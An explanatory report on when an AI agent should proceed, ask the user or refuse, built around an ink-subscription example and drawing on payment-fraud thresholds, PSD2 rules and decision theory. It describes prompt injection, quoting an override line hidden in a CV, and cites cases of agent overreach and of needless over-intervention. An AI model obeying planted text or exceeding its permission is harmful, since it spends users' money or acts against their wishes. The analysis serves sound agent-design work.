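# When an AI agent should ask again for permission, proceed, or refuse

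## The possible responses and the kinds of permission

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks using outside tools, such as a file system, a mailbox or a payment service. The user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps. When it reaches a step that the user's words neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude, it can proceed, ask the user, or refuse. Computer security has long dealt with a simpler form of this problem, in which a person or program has a fixed list of permitted actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that such a list is hard to write for an agent, which can take an almost arbitrary range of actions and may behave differently from one run to the next.

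Suppose that in January a user tells a shopping agent to reorder printer ink whenever it runs low. The agent buys the same cartridge for €38 each time. In June the ink runs low again, and the only listing is a subscription from an unknown seller. The user presumably meant "reorder" as buying another cartridge like the last one, whereas a subscription keeps charging the card after the ink has arrived. The January instruction literally covers the subscription too, and the user did not rule it out, most likely because it never came to mind.

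The agent buys things through tool calls. The model receives a description of each available tool and writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. A host program then executes the request and returns the result, which may influence the model's next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats any such request as subject to authorization, even one that only reads data. In June, the call would name the seller and the subscription, and the agent has to decide whether to send it.

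### Four responses

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should check with their users, distinguishes four things an agent can do with a proposed action.

- It can proceed, which means carrying out the action without asking the user. This is right when the agent has both enough permission and enough information. In June it would simply sign up.
- It can ask for permission. The action is possible and the agent knows exactly what it would do, but the user should approve it first: "The only ink on sale is a subscription from this seller, at this price. Shall I take it?"
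- It can ask for a missing fact, without which it cannot complete the call. Perhaps the subscription form requires the number of pages the user prints in a month, and the agent does not know.
- It can refuse, which means not carrying out the action and saying so. Pochampally reserves this for actions that are harmful, prohibited or otherwise inappropriate. If the seller's form demanded the user's online banking password, the agent should refuse to supply it. A mere lack of permission, or of a fact, calls for a question instead.

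Asking for information is different from asking for permission, though the two are easy to confuse because both interrupt the user and wait for an answer. The reply "about forty pages" lets the agent complete the form but doesn't give it permission to subscribe, while "yes, subscribe" gives permission but not the information the agent needs to complete the form.

Pochampally's scenarios include clear cases of missing information and of missing permission. In one, the user wants the final report in the archive folder, but two files in different folders are named final_report.pdf, and both were edited that day. The agent must ask which one to move, however much freedom the user has given it. In another, the agent considers moving a calendar entry named Project Sync to 3 PM. The tool call is the same whether the user asked for the move or only asked about tomorrow's conflicts. If the user only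 asked about conflicts, the agent has every fact it needs, but the user hasn't asked it to change anything.

The agent should therefore usually ask for the missing fact before it asks for permission. If a user says yes to "Shall I set up the subscription?" before anyone has mentioned page counts, the agent has to pick a number, and perhaps with it the monthly charge. Access to the printer's page counter would spare the user the factual question, but the agent would still need to ask for permission.

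An agent's refusal is also different from a block, which a mechanism outside the agent imposes. If the user's bank rejects recurring charges from new sellers, it blocks the subscription whatever the agent decided. Both can happen in Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. According to its documentation, the program around the model enforces the permission rules, while written instructions to the model influence what it attempts but don't change what the program allows.

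A refusal therefore depends on the model's judgment, and can fail if the model misreads the situation. A block depends instead on the wording of its rule. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with "git push", which send code to another repository, will miss the same command when an option comes between the two words. So the agent cannot infer what the user wants from the absence of a block, and a successful block is not evidence that the agent would have held back by itself.

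### Instructions, approvals and standing permissions

Users give permission in more than one form. An instruction states a task and leaves the agent to work out the steps. An approval is a yes to one particular action. A standing permission, given once, covers later actions of some kind. The January sentence about ink was both an instruction and a standing permission. It was not an approval, since the user had no particular seller, product or price to approve.

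Claude Code offers a one-time approval and a standing permission in the same prompt. Before it runs a project's tests with the command "npm test", it can show the user the command and offer a plain yes, a longer yes that also stops future questions about commands with the same beginning, and a no. Some prompts also include an option to hand later reviews to an automatic classifier. The plain yes covers only this run, while the longer yes saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A user who has read one command can therefore allow many others like it with one keystroke. As a safeguard, Anthropic offers the longer yes only where the prompt can show everything that it would allow.

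Shopping has the same division. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is a specification for purchases that agents make on behalf of users. In one of its modes, the user sees the finished checkout and approves both it and the payment. In the other, the user approves a set of constraints, and the agent later buys whatever satisfies them while the user is absent. AP2's *Life of a Transaction* gives the example of an order to buy certain shoes when the price drops below $100. In this mode, the user approves the agent's understanding of the request rather than a final cart, so a misunderstanding at that stage can lead to a purchase that the user doesn't check first.

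The protocol's overview names the two records a Cart Mandate and an Intent Mandate, and AP2 gives a sample Intent Mandate from an earlier version. The sample has fields for a plain-language description, the permitted merchants, the exact products, whether the purchase must be refundable, an expiry date, and whether the user has to confirm the cart. The January instruction supplies only the description. The user was not unusually careless, since the sample mandate, for "cool red shoes", also leaves the merchants and products open.

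The purchases since January do not necessarily fill the gaps, even if a run of identical orders looks like a settled preference. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) caution against inferring such a preference even where the user clicked "allow" every time. The clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Michael and Roesner have a related worry about systems that turn a user's choice on one occasion into a lasting policy, with no way to prevent or reverse the change. Such systems treat a decision made once as valid in all later circumstances.

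In the ink case, the inference fails for a simpler reason. Even if the user was delighted with every cartridge, the history contains only single purchases at €38 and no decisions about recurring charges.

A refusal can be just as hard to apply to new cases. Salerno and colleagues contrast forbidding an agent to read a password file with forbidding any action that requires the password. An agent told only "no" may look for another way to reach the same goal. That is welcome if only reading the file was forbidden, but a breach of trust if the user meant to forbid any action that requires the password. Similarly, if the user turns down the June subscription, the agent has to work out whether the user objected to this seller or to subscriptions in general.

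### What the agent can do and what it may do

With a shop account and a stored card, the agent can take out the subscription, just as it was able to buy a television in January. Having the tools for an action does not mean that an agent has permission to take it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines *K*<sub>g</sub> as the set of actions that agent *g* is technically capable of, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings. The agent's effective authority is a subset of *K*<sub>g</sub>, and the size of *K*<sub>g</sub> does not determine which subset. In the paper's example, a research agent could compose a valid request to a stockbroker, although its authority excludes placing orders.

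The same paper separates authority from feasibility, meaning whether circumstances allow a particular request to succeed. In June, the subscription is the only feasible purchase because no other ink is on offer. This does not extend the agent's permission, though an agent bent on finishing its task might treat it as a reason to go ahead.

Formal permission also does not always match what the user had in mind. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. It broke no access rule, but this was overreach, which is an action meant to help that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed.

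Computer security distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is speaking, from authorization, which establishes what that person allows. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing in which identity links each agent action to a user. That link does not determine what the agent may do without asking. For the same user, the agent can edit files in the user's own project directories without a prompt but must always ask before it submits a workflow. Similarly, a fingerprint or password could prove that the account holder gave the shopping agent the January instruction, but not that the instruction extends to a subscription.

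In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, exploiting the agent's difficulty in telling who is speaking. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The post explains that a language model processes both instructions and data as text to continue, with no inherent boundary between them.

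The unknown seller's page could contain a hidden line of this sort, stating that the buyer has already agreed to monthly deliveries. Such a line has no authority, even if worded exactly as the user would have worded it, because the agent can learn the price from the page but not what the user permits.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

Pochampally uses "under-intervention" for cases where an agent acts although the user would object, and "over-intervention" for cases where it stops although the user would not, and measures both against the judgments of human annotators. In the ink case, under-intervention puts a monthly charge on the card of someone who wanted a cartridge. Over-intervention leaves the printer empty although the user would gladly have taken the subscription. Asking counts as stopping here, because the action waits for the answer. A message in March to check whether the usual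 €38 cartridge is still all right would therefore be a small over-intervention.

An agent that always asks makes the second error often and still does not rule out the first. People who receive too many requests stop reading them closely (approval fatigue), and Michael and Roesner note that overwhelmed users often grant more than they should. The agent then has approval for an action that the user would have rejected after reading the request properly. A user who has to confirm every cartridge also still does a good part of the chore that the agent was supposed to take over.

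Under a "never ask" rule, the agent has to settle every doubtful case by itself. If it always proceeds when in doubt, it will sign some users up for subscriptions they don't want, and if it always refuses, other users will run out of ink needlessly. Better judgment about people in general would reduce both errors but not eliminate them, because two users who gave the same instruction in January may feel differently about subscriptions in June. Sometimes the agent can find out what its user wants only by asking.

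How often an agent should ask depends on how serious its errors are, as well as how many it makes. An unwanted subscription costs money every month until someone notices it, while a needless question takes a few seconds of attention. An empty printer may do no harm, or it may cause someone to miss a deadline. Banks face the same imbalance when a card payment looks suspicious, and they set the thresholds in their fraud systems accordingly.

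## How fraud detection sets thresholds when errors cost unequal amounts

When a bank receives a payment, a statistical model uses the amount, the merchant and the customer's history to estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent. If the bank can only allow or block the payment, blocking whatever is more likely fraudulent than honest is suitable only if blocking an honest payment is as bad as allowing a fraudulent one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms implicitly use this 50% threshold because they are designed to maximize accuracy.

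Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose that a payment is fraudulent with probability *p*, that allowing a fraudulent payment costs *L*, and that blocking an honest one costs *B*. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, allowing the payment costs *pL* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, so blocking is cheaper when

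*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The cut-off is the probability of fraud above which blocking a payment costs less on average than allowing it. It equals the cost of wrongly blocking a customer divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed fraud. If a missed fraud costs €1,000 and a wrongly blocked customer costs €50, the cut-off is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. The bank should then block a payment with a 6% chance of fraud, even though 94 in 100 such payments are legitimate.

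The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A bank that cannot put a price on annoying a customer can still apply the rule if it judges a missed fraud to be about twenty times worse. The costs need not be monetary, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

Correct decisions can also have value. In Elkan's illustration for card payments, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20, since it may prevent further fraud, while refusing an honest one loses $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The cut-off for refusing is then about 34% for a $20 purchase, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000. It falls because the loss from a missed fraud grows with the amount, while the loss from annoying an honest customer stays at $20.

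### Checking instead of blocking

A bank can also hold a suspicious payment and contact the cardholder. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, give this check a fixed cost, *c*<sub>f</sub>, which the bank pays whether the payment proves honest or fraudulent. A fraud that the bank misses costs the amount of the payment, *A*. Allowing the payment therefore has an expected cost of *pA*, against a certain cost of *c*<sub>f</sub> for checking, and the bank should check when

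*p* > *c*<sub>f</sub> / *A*.

One example is a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud. Allowing it has an expected loss of €100, so a €10 check is worth making even though the transfer is probably legitimate. For a transfer of this size, the check is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. That cut-off rises to 10% for a €100 transfer and 50% for a €20 one. A transfer of less than €10 is never worth checking, because the check would cost more than the fraud.

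Unequal error costs also change how a bank should judge its fraud model. One data set that Höppner and colleagues use contains 284,807 card payments, of which 492 are fraudulent. A model that labelled every payment legitimate would be right more than 99.8% of the time but would prevent no fraud. Höppner and colleagues therefore measure savings, which is the value of the fraud the model catches, minus the cost of the checks, as a share of the value of all fraud.

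The flat €10 depends on the assumptions that a check always uncovers the truth and that honest customers don't mind it. Höppner and colleagues note that a bank could replace the fixed cost with one that reflects how much the check inconveniences the cardholder. An online shop has particular reason to do so, since a customer whose order it delays may buy elsewhere.

### When a check may cost the sale

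*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide whether to pass an order or send it to a human investigator. The formula uses the order's price *v* and its fraud score *s*, which is treated as a probability. It also includes the profit margin *m*, the share *d* of the price that the company loses to a fraudulent order, the cost *c* of an investigation, and a friction cost *f*, such as a coupon or lost future business, for each honest customer the company investigates.

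Passing the order brings a profit of *vm* if it is honest and a loss of *vd* if it is not. Investigating costs *c*, plus *f* if the customer was honest. Comparing the two expected profits gives the condition for passing:

*s* < (*c* + *f* + *vm*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

This boundary is a hyperbola when plotted against price. The table compares it with a flat check costing 10. It uses illustrative values in Amazon's formula, not Amazon's own, with a 10% margin, a 90% loss, an investigation cost of 10 and a friction cost of 20.

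| Amount | Cut-off with a flat check (Höppner and colleagues) | Cut-off with margin and friction (Butler and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 500 | 2% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

Butler and colleagues reject the simpler method of multiplying price by score and investigating any order for which the result exceeds a fixed sum. They argue that the company would then investigate almost every expensive order and delay honest customers. Höppner and colleagues, however, derive exactly this method. Their rule, *p* > *c*<sub>f</sub>/*A*, is equivalent to *pA* > *c*<sub>f</sub>, where *p* is the score, *A* is the price and *c*<sub>f</sub> is the fixed sum. Butler's rule and Höppner's both follow from Elkan's and differ only in the cost they assign to a check.

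With Amazon's formula, the cut-off never falls below *m*/(*m* + *d*), which is 10% in this example, because Butler and colleagues count no profit from an honest order once the company investigates it, as if every such customer cancelled. If every honest customer waited and completed the purchase, the cut-off would be (*c* + *f*)/(*vd* + *f*), and for the order of 5,000 it would drop from 11% to 0.7%. A shop therefore needs to know how many honest customers leave when it makes them wait. For expensive orders, that number can matter more than the investigator's wage.

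Butler and colleagues' chart of production results shows lower fraud losses with the system than without it. But the comparison tests the system's method of combining several fraud indicators into one score. It doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary, so it doesn't establish whether this boundary is right. They also observe that fraudsters probe for the boundary and gather just below it, so the system gives orders near the boundary more weight when it learns from new cases.

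### Accept, challenge or reject

Many payment systems can accept a payment, reject it or issue a step-up challenge. The challenge is an extra check, such as a one-time code or a fingerprint, that the system requires only when a login or payment looks risky. These options resemble an agent's choice to proceed, refuse or ask, although a challenge mainly tests who is paying rather than what that person wants.

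Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, assign an expected cost to each option. Their paper, from May 2026, is a proposal without an experiment. In their notation, *p* is the probability that the user is an impostor, *c*<sub>FA</sub> the cost of accepting an impostor (a false accept), and *c*<sub>FR</sub> the cost of rejecting a legitimate user (a false reject). A challenge costs *c*<sub>CH</sub> in friction and succeeds with probability ρ, which here means that it lets in the legitimate user or stops the impostor. The expected costs are:

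- accept: *p* *c*<sub>FA</sub>
- reject: (1 − *p*) *c*<sub>FR</sub>
- challenge: *c*<sub>CH</sub> + *p*(1 − ρ) *c*<sub>FA</sub> + (1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) *c*<sub>FR</sub>

In the earlier example, a false accept costs €1,000 and a false reject costs €50. If the bank can also issue a challenge that costs €2 and succeeds 90% of the time, accepting is cheapest when the probability of fraud is below about 0.8%, rejecting is cheapest above about 30%, and challenging is cheapest in between. Without the challenge, the single cut-off would be the 4.8% calculated earlier. The challenge therefore replaces many rejections and some acceptances that would have been sensible without it.

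The width of the middle range depends heavily on ρ. The expected cost of a challenge is its price plus (1 − ρ) times the sum of the expected costs of accepting and rejecting. At ρ = 0.5, this is the average of those two costs plus €2, which is never less than the cheaper of the two. A challenge that succeeds only half the time is therefore useless at any probability of fraud. At ρ = 1, a challenge costs only *c*<sub>CH</sub>, and the lower cut-off becomes *c*<sub>CH</sub>/*c*<sub>FA</sub>, which is the rule of Höppner and colleagues.

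A single ρ is a simplification. A legitimate user may fail because the phone is in another room, and an impostor may pass by tricking the user into reading out the code. These errors have different causes and very different costs, so a bank using this model would do better to estimate their rates separately.

A challenge is useful only if its result could change what the bank does. Khadka and Das express this as the value of information. Leaving aside a term for the privacy cost of the extra data, it is

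VoI = min<sub>a</sub> Risk(*a*) − E[min<sub>a</sub> Risk(*a* | *Z*)] − *c*<sub>CH</sub>.

The first term is the cost of the best action now, the second is the expected cost of the best action once the bank has seen the result *Z*, and the last is the cost of the challenge. With a 4% chance of fraud, accepting at once costs €40 on average and rejecting costs €48. The 90% reliable challenge reduces the expected cost of errors from €40 to €8.80, so it saves €31.20, or €29.20 after subtracting the cost of the challenge.

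With a 0.1% chance of fraud, a failed challenge would raise the probability only to about 0.9%. That is still below the 4.8% threshold, so the bank would accept the payment whether the challenge was passed or failed, and the €2 would be wasted. The paper's diagram mistakenly calls for a challenge when the value of information exceeds the challenge's cost, although the definition of that value already subtracts the cost. A system that followed the diagram literally would challenge too rarely.

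### Scores that are not probabilities

These cut-offs work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 payments with an estimated 2% chance of fraud are fraudulent. A model can rank payments well, from least to most suspicious, without being calibrated.

*SecureBank* (Biao, 2025), which proposes a security architecture for banks, provides an extreme example. Biao trained a simple model on the same 284,807 card payments and treated a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. By Elkan's rule, the cut-off should be 1/51, or about 2%. But when Biao tried every score in a validation set as the cut-off, 0.9991 gave the lowest total cost. The training had given the few fraudulent payments as much total weight as the many honest ones, so Biao calls the output a risk score rather than a probability.

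The cut-off of 0.9991 caught 76 of the 99 frauds in 56,962 further payments and raised 31 false alarms. Biao's result is based on two days of data and an assumed cost ratio, so this cut-off has no use elsewhere. The result does show that a bank should not apply a formula's cut-off to whatever score its software produces.

When a fraud model's scores are not reliable probabilities, a bank has two options. It can search for the cut-off that works best on past payments, as Biao did and as Elkan recommends for one kind of classifier whose estimates lie too close to 0 or 1. Or it can convert the scores into probabilities by fitting a curve between scores and observed fraud rates. Khadka and Das name two standard techniques for this, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Searching is enough when the costs are the same for every payment. If the cut-off changes with the amount, the bank needs probabilities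 because it has to multiply them by a different loss for each payment.

A model can also lose calibration when circumstances change. A probability that was correct when 1 payment in 1,000 was fraudulent is too low once the rate reaches 1 in 100, even if frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. Elkan derives a correction, which requires knowing the new rate. Customers and fraudsters also change their behaviour, so Khadka and Das recommend monitoring losses over a moving period and adjusting the thresholds.

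### Losses too large to average

Comparing policies by expected cost alone ignores whether losses are small and frequent or large and rare. Suppose one policy loses €10 every day, while another loses nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and €9,000 on the remaining day. The second loses less on average, €9 a day, so the rule of least expected cost selects it. That is reasonable for a large bank, but a small firm that could not survive a €9,000 loss should probably choose the first policy and accept an average loss that is €1 a day higher.

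Khadka and Das allow for this by adding a penalty for the worst cases, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At the 99% level, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. It is €10 for the first policy. For the second, the worst 10 days in 1,000 contain one loss of €9,000 and nine of zero, so CVaR is €900. The model adds β times CVaR to the expected loss, and the first policy becomes preferable when β exceeds about 0.001.

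The paper justifies the penalty by arguing that breaches, although infrequent, account for most financial losses. Choosing β is difficult, and the paper offers no method for it. If β is too high, the bank will challenge or reject many honest customers to avoid an event that may never happen. Past data will not help much, because a loss that occurs on one day in 1,000 has only about a 30% chance of appearing in a year's records.

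### A legal version of the cut-off

European law applies a similar idea to online payments. The second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, generally requires strong customer authentication, meaning the payer must prove their identity with at least two independent factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. Under Article 18 of the detailed standards, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), a payment provider can skip this step for a remote payment only if its fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate, the amount is within the limit attached to that rate, and a real-time analysis finds no warning signs, such as abnormal spending.

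The Art of Service's *PSD2 SCA RTS-A18*, a compliance vendor's summary, lists the limits as €100, €250 and €500. The reference fraud rates are stricter for larger amounts. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), written when the rules were still in draft, explains that a provider with less fraud may skip the challenge for larger payments, and that a provider loses the exemption if it exceeds its reference rate for two quarters in a row. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirms that the rates also differ between card payments and credit transfers.

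Like the cut-off *c*<sub>f</sub>/*A*, the law thus allows less fraud as the amount rises, though in steps rather than along a curve. A larger difference is that the reference rate applies to the provider as a whole. The regulation's chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the provider's rate as the value of its fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments of that type over 90 days. A provider with a low fraud rate can therefore skip the challenge for a payment that a provider with a higher rate must challenge, even if the two payments are equally risky. Consult Hyperion also noted that, because the rate is based on value, a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify.

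For online card purchases, the decision usually takes place within 3-D Secure, a protocol that connects the shop with the bank that issued the card. The shop's side sends the bank details of the purchase, the device and the customer, and the bank assesses the risk. The bank can authenticate the payment from these data alone, without the customer noticing, which the protocol calls the frictionless route. It can also challenge the customer by asking for a code or a confirmation in its app before the purchase can continue, or it can decline to authenticate the payment.

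### Fraud with and without the challenge

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives fraud rates for payments with and without strong authentication up to the end of 2024. For card payments within the European Economic Area in 2024, the fraud rate without strong authentication was twice the rate with it, both by value and by number of payments. Where the shop's payment provider was outside the area, it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number.

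Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among authenticated transfers than among exempt ones. Providers tend to challenge larger and riskier transfers and exempt safer ones, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts, so the EBA and ECB do not conclude that the challenge fails. The same selection probably affects the card figures, so the twofold difference does not measure how much fraud the challenge prevents. Measuring that would require challenging some payments at random and comparing them with similar payments that the provider let through.

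In 2024, fraud made up 0.08–0.09% by value of the remote card payments that providers exempted after a risk analysis, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments. If the rate were 0.08% for every amount, the expected fraud would be 8 cents on a €100 payment and 40 cents on a €500 one. Even a challenge that stopped all of this fraud would be worthwhile only if the customer's time and the risk of an abandoned purchase were worth less than that. On these figures, skipping the challenge is easy to justify for small payments.

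Much fraud also gets past a challenge because the real account holder completes it. In 2024, about 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value involved fraudsters manipulating the payer into making the payment. EBA (2025) warned that fraudsters increasingly target exempt payments or persuade legitimate users to authenticate fraudulent ones. In Khadka and Das's model, such persuasion lowers ρ for fraudulent payments, so the bank should rely less on the challenge.

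The cut-off also depends on whose losses the bank counts. A provider that uses an exemption is liable for unauthorized payments, so it has a reason to use the exemption carefully. But users bore about 85% of all losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, and 38% for cards. If a bank expected to bear 15% of a €1,000 fraud and ignored the customer's share, it would count a loss of only €150, and the cut-off for a €10 check would rise from 1% to 6.7%. The bank would then let through some payments that it would stop if it also counted the customer's losses.

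The official figures give no corresponding rate for honest payments that banks wrongly declined or customers abandoned at the challenge, because the reporting duty covers only fraud. A bank therefore has to estimate *c*<sub>FR</sub> and *c*<sub>CH</sub> itself. Khadka and Das suggest testing different challenge procedures on randomly chosen customers and measuring how many drop out.

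## When asking costs less than proceeding or refusing

An agent's question, like a bank's challenge, costs a little each time and sometimes gives the wrong result. Khadka and Das give a challenge a single success rate, but for an agent it is better to keep the two kinds of wrong answer apart. A user who approves an unwanted subscription may lose a lot of money, while a user who turns down a wanted one merely has an empty printer. The simplest model includes only the first error and assumes that users always approve an action they want. It needs five quantities:

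- *p*, the probability that the user would object to the action
- *L*, the loss if the agent carries out an unwanted action
- *B*, the loss if the agent fails to carry out a wanted one
- *k*, the cost of asking, mainly the user's time and attention
- *m*, the probability that the user, when asked, approves an unwanted action

Proceeding does harm only if the user objects to the action, so its expected loss is *pL*. Refusing loses the benefit *B* only if the user wanted the action, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Asking always adds a loss of *k*, and the user may still approve an unwanted action, with probability *m*, and incur the loss *L*. The expected loss from asking is therefore *k* + *pmL*.

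Asking is cheaper than proceeding when *k* + *pmL* < *pL*, or

*p* > *k* / ((1 − *m*)*L*).

The denominator is the loss that a question prevents, on average, when the action is unwanted. With *m* = 0, this is the rule of Höppner and colleagues for checking a payment. Asking is cheaper than refusing when *k* + *pmL* < (1 − *p*)*B*, or

*p* < (*B* − *k*) / (*B* + *mL*).

Between these two cut-offs, the agent should ask. Below the lower one it should proceed, and above the upper one it should refuse.

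### The ink subscription in numbers

Suppose the unknown seller charges €20 a month and the user would take ten months to notice, so *L* is €200. Going without the subscription means a trip to a shop, which the user would pay €10 to avoid. A question takes half a minute of the user's attention, worth €0.50. The amounts are invented, but a recurring charge could plausibly make an unwanted purchase twenty times as bad as a missed one.

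If the agent cannot ask, it should refuse whenever *p* is above 10/210, or 4.8%. If it can ask a user who never answers wrongly, it should ask when *p* is between 0.25% and 95%. Below 0.25%, proceeding loses less on average than the 50 cents it costs to ask, and above 95%, refusing loses less than that.

If the user approves four in ten of the unwanted actions that the agent proposes, the range of *p* in which asking costs least shrinks to between 0.42% and 10.6%. At *p* = 2%, proceeding costs €4 on average, refusing costs €9.80, and asking costs €2.10, of which €1.60 comes from mistaken approvals.

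| Unwanted actions the user approves (*m*) | Proceed below | Ask between | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% and 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.28% | 0.28% and 31.7% | 31.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.42% | 0.42% and 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.25% | 1.25% and 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 4.8% | never | 4.8% |

The asking range vanishes when *m* reaches 1 − *k*/*B* − *k*/*L*, which is about 0.95 here. Beyond that point, the agent should act as if it couldn't reach the user. Solving the same condition for *k* gives the highest cost at which a question can be worth asking, (1 − *m*)*BL*/(*B* + *L*). This is €9.52 with perfect answers and €5.71 at *m* = 0.4. These maximums apply only when *p* is 4.8%, where proceeding and refusing are equally bad.

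### Why worse answers lead to more refusals

At *p* = 30%, proceeding costs €60 and refusing costs €7. If *m* is 0.4, asking costs €24.50, so the agent should refuse. If *m* is 0.1, asking costs €6.50, so the agent should ask, though *p* is only just below the upper cut-off of 31.7%. The two cases differ only in how carefully the user reads the question.

Raising *m* from 0 to 0.4 moves the lower cut-off by less than two tenths of a percentage point and the upper one by 84 points, so in nearly all the cases where the agent stops asking, it refuses instead. A mistaken approval does the same damage as proceeding without asking, while a refusal costs at most €10 however carelessly the user reads. Mistaken approvals are rare when *p* is small, because there are few unwanted actions to approve, but they become more common as *p* grows, and each costs twenty times as much as a missed subscription.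 At *m* = 1, asking has the same result as proceeding but costs 50 cents more.

The case for asking grows stronger as an action becomes more doubtful, but only up to the upper cut-off. When most users do not want an action but many would approve it if asked, asking can get permission for something the user does not want.

A smaller loss moves the range for asking back up. If the user could cancel the subscription after one month, *L* would be €20, and with *m* = 0.4 the range would run from 4.2% to 52.8%. The agent could then proceed in many cases where it previously had to ask, and ask in many where it had to refuse.

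Users also sometimes turn down actions they want, or never see the question. If this happens with probability *n*, asking costs an extra (1 − *p*)*nB*. With *n* = 5% and the original *L* of €200, the lower cut-off roughly doubles, from 0.42% to 0.83%, while the upper one falls only from 10.6% to 10.1%. Near the lower cut-off almost every action is wanted, so lost approvals add nearly 50 cents to the average cost of a question, about as much as the interruption itself.

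### Earlier versions of the rule

Engineers faced this choice long before AI agents existed. In a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of IBM studied machines that sort patterns, such as printed characters, into classes. When a classification was too uncertain, the machine could "reject" the pattern, which meant sending it for another scan or to a human inspector. This kind of rejection is closer to what this report calls asking than to refusing.

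Under Chow's rule, a machine rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class is below 1 − *t*. The threshold *t* is how much more a rejection costs than a correct reading, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct reading. If an inspection costs one twentieth as much as an error and a correct reading costs nothing, the machine should hand over for inspection every character it is less than 95% sure of.

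With two classes, Chow's rule is a special case of the two cut-offs. Setting *L* = *B* = 1, *k* = *t* and *m* = 0 gives a range for asking from *t* to 1 − *t*, here from 5% to 95%. The range is symmetrical because Chow treats all errors as equally bad, gives every rejection the same penalty, and doesn't allow for an inspector's mistakes.

Chow also worked out how quickly the benefit of further rejections falls. The machine would have read some of the rejected patterns correctly, and their share grows as the rule becomes more cautious. At a threshold of *t* = 0.05, a hundred further rejections prevent only about five errors. For the ink agent with *m* = 0.4, the equivalent at the lower cut-off is 240 questions for each unwanted purchase. Those questions cost €120 and save €120 on average, because the user catches only six in ten unwanted purchases.

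A doctor can likewise withhold treatment, order a test, or treat at once. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derive a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the first, treats without a test above the second, and between them orders the test and acts on the result. The thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

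Here the treatment corresponds to the agent's action, and the probability of disease to the chance that the user wants that action. A false positive leads the doctor to treat a healthy patient, much as a mistaken yes leads the agent to buy an unwanted subscription, so the test's false-positive rate corresponds to *m*. A missed disease corresponds to *n*, where the user turns down an action they want.

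In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that Pauker and Kassirer's derivation treats a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests return a number rather than a yes or no, and the best cutoff between healthy and ill depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan shows that ignoring this makes doctors test too little.

Treating *m* as fixed may make an agent ask too rarely for a similar reason, because the agent can choose how to ask. Suppose it could require the user to type in the monthly charge before approving, and that this stricter question cost €1.50 instead of €0.50 but cut *m* from 0.4 to 0.1. The plain question would be better up to *p* = 1.7%. Above that, the stricter one would be better, and refusing would become the cheapest option only at 28.3% instead of 10.6%.

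*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this choice to software assistants. Horvitz's program LookOut, built at Microsoft Research, read each email the user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigns each response two values, one for when the user wants to schedule something and one for when the user doesn't. Each response's expected value, plotted against the probability, is a straight line, and the program chooses the response whose line is highest. The highest line changes at two probabilities, so the program does nothing below the first, asks between them, and acts above the second.

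Horvitz uses the probability that the user wants the action, which corresponds to 1 − *p*. On that scale, with *m* = 0.4, the ink agent would do nothing below 89.4%, ask between 89.4% and 99.6%, and subscribe without asking above 99.6%.

His values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. If an interruption costs €2 because the user is giving a presentation, the ink agent's range for asking narrows from 0.42–10.6% to 1.7–8.9%.

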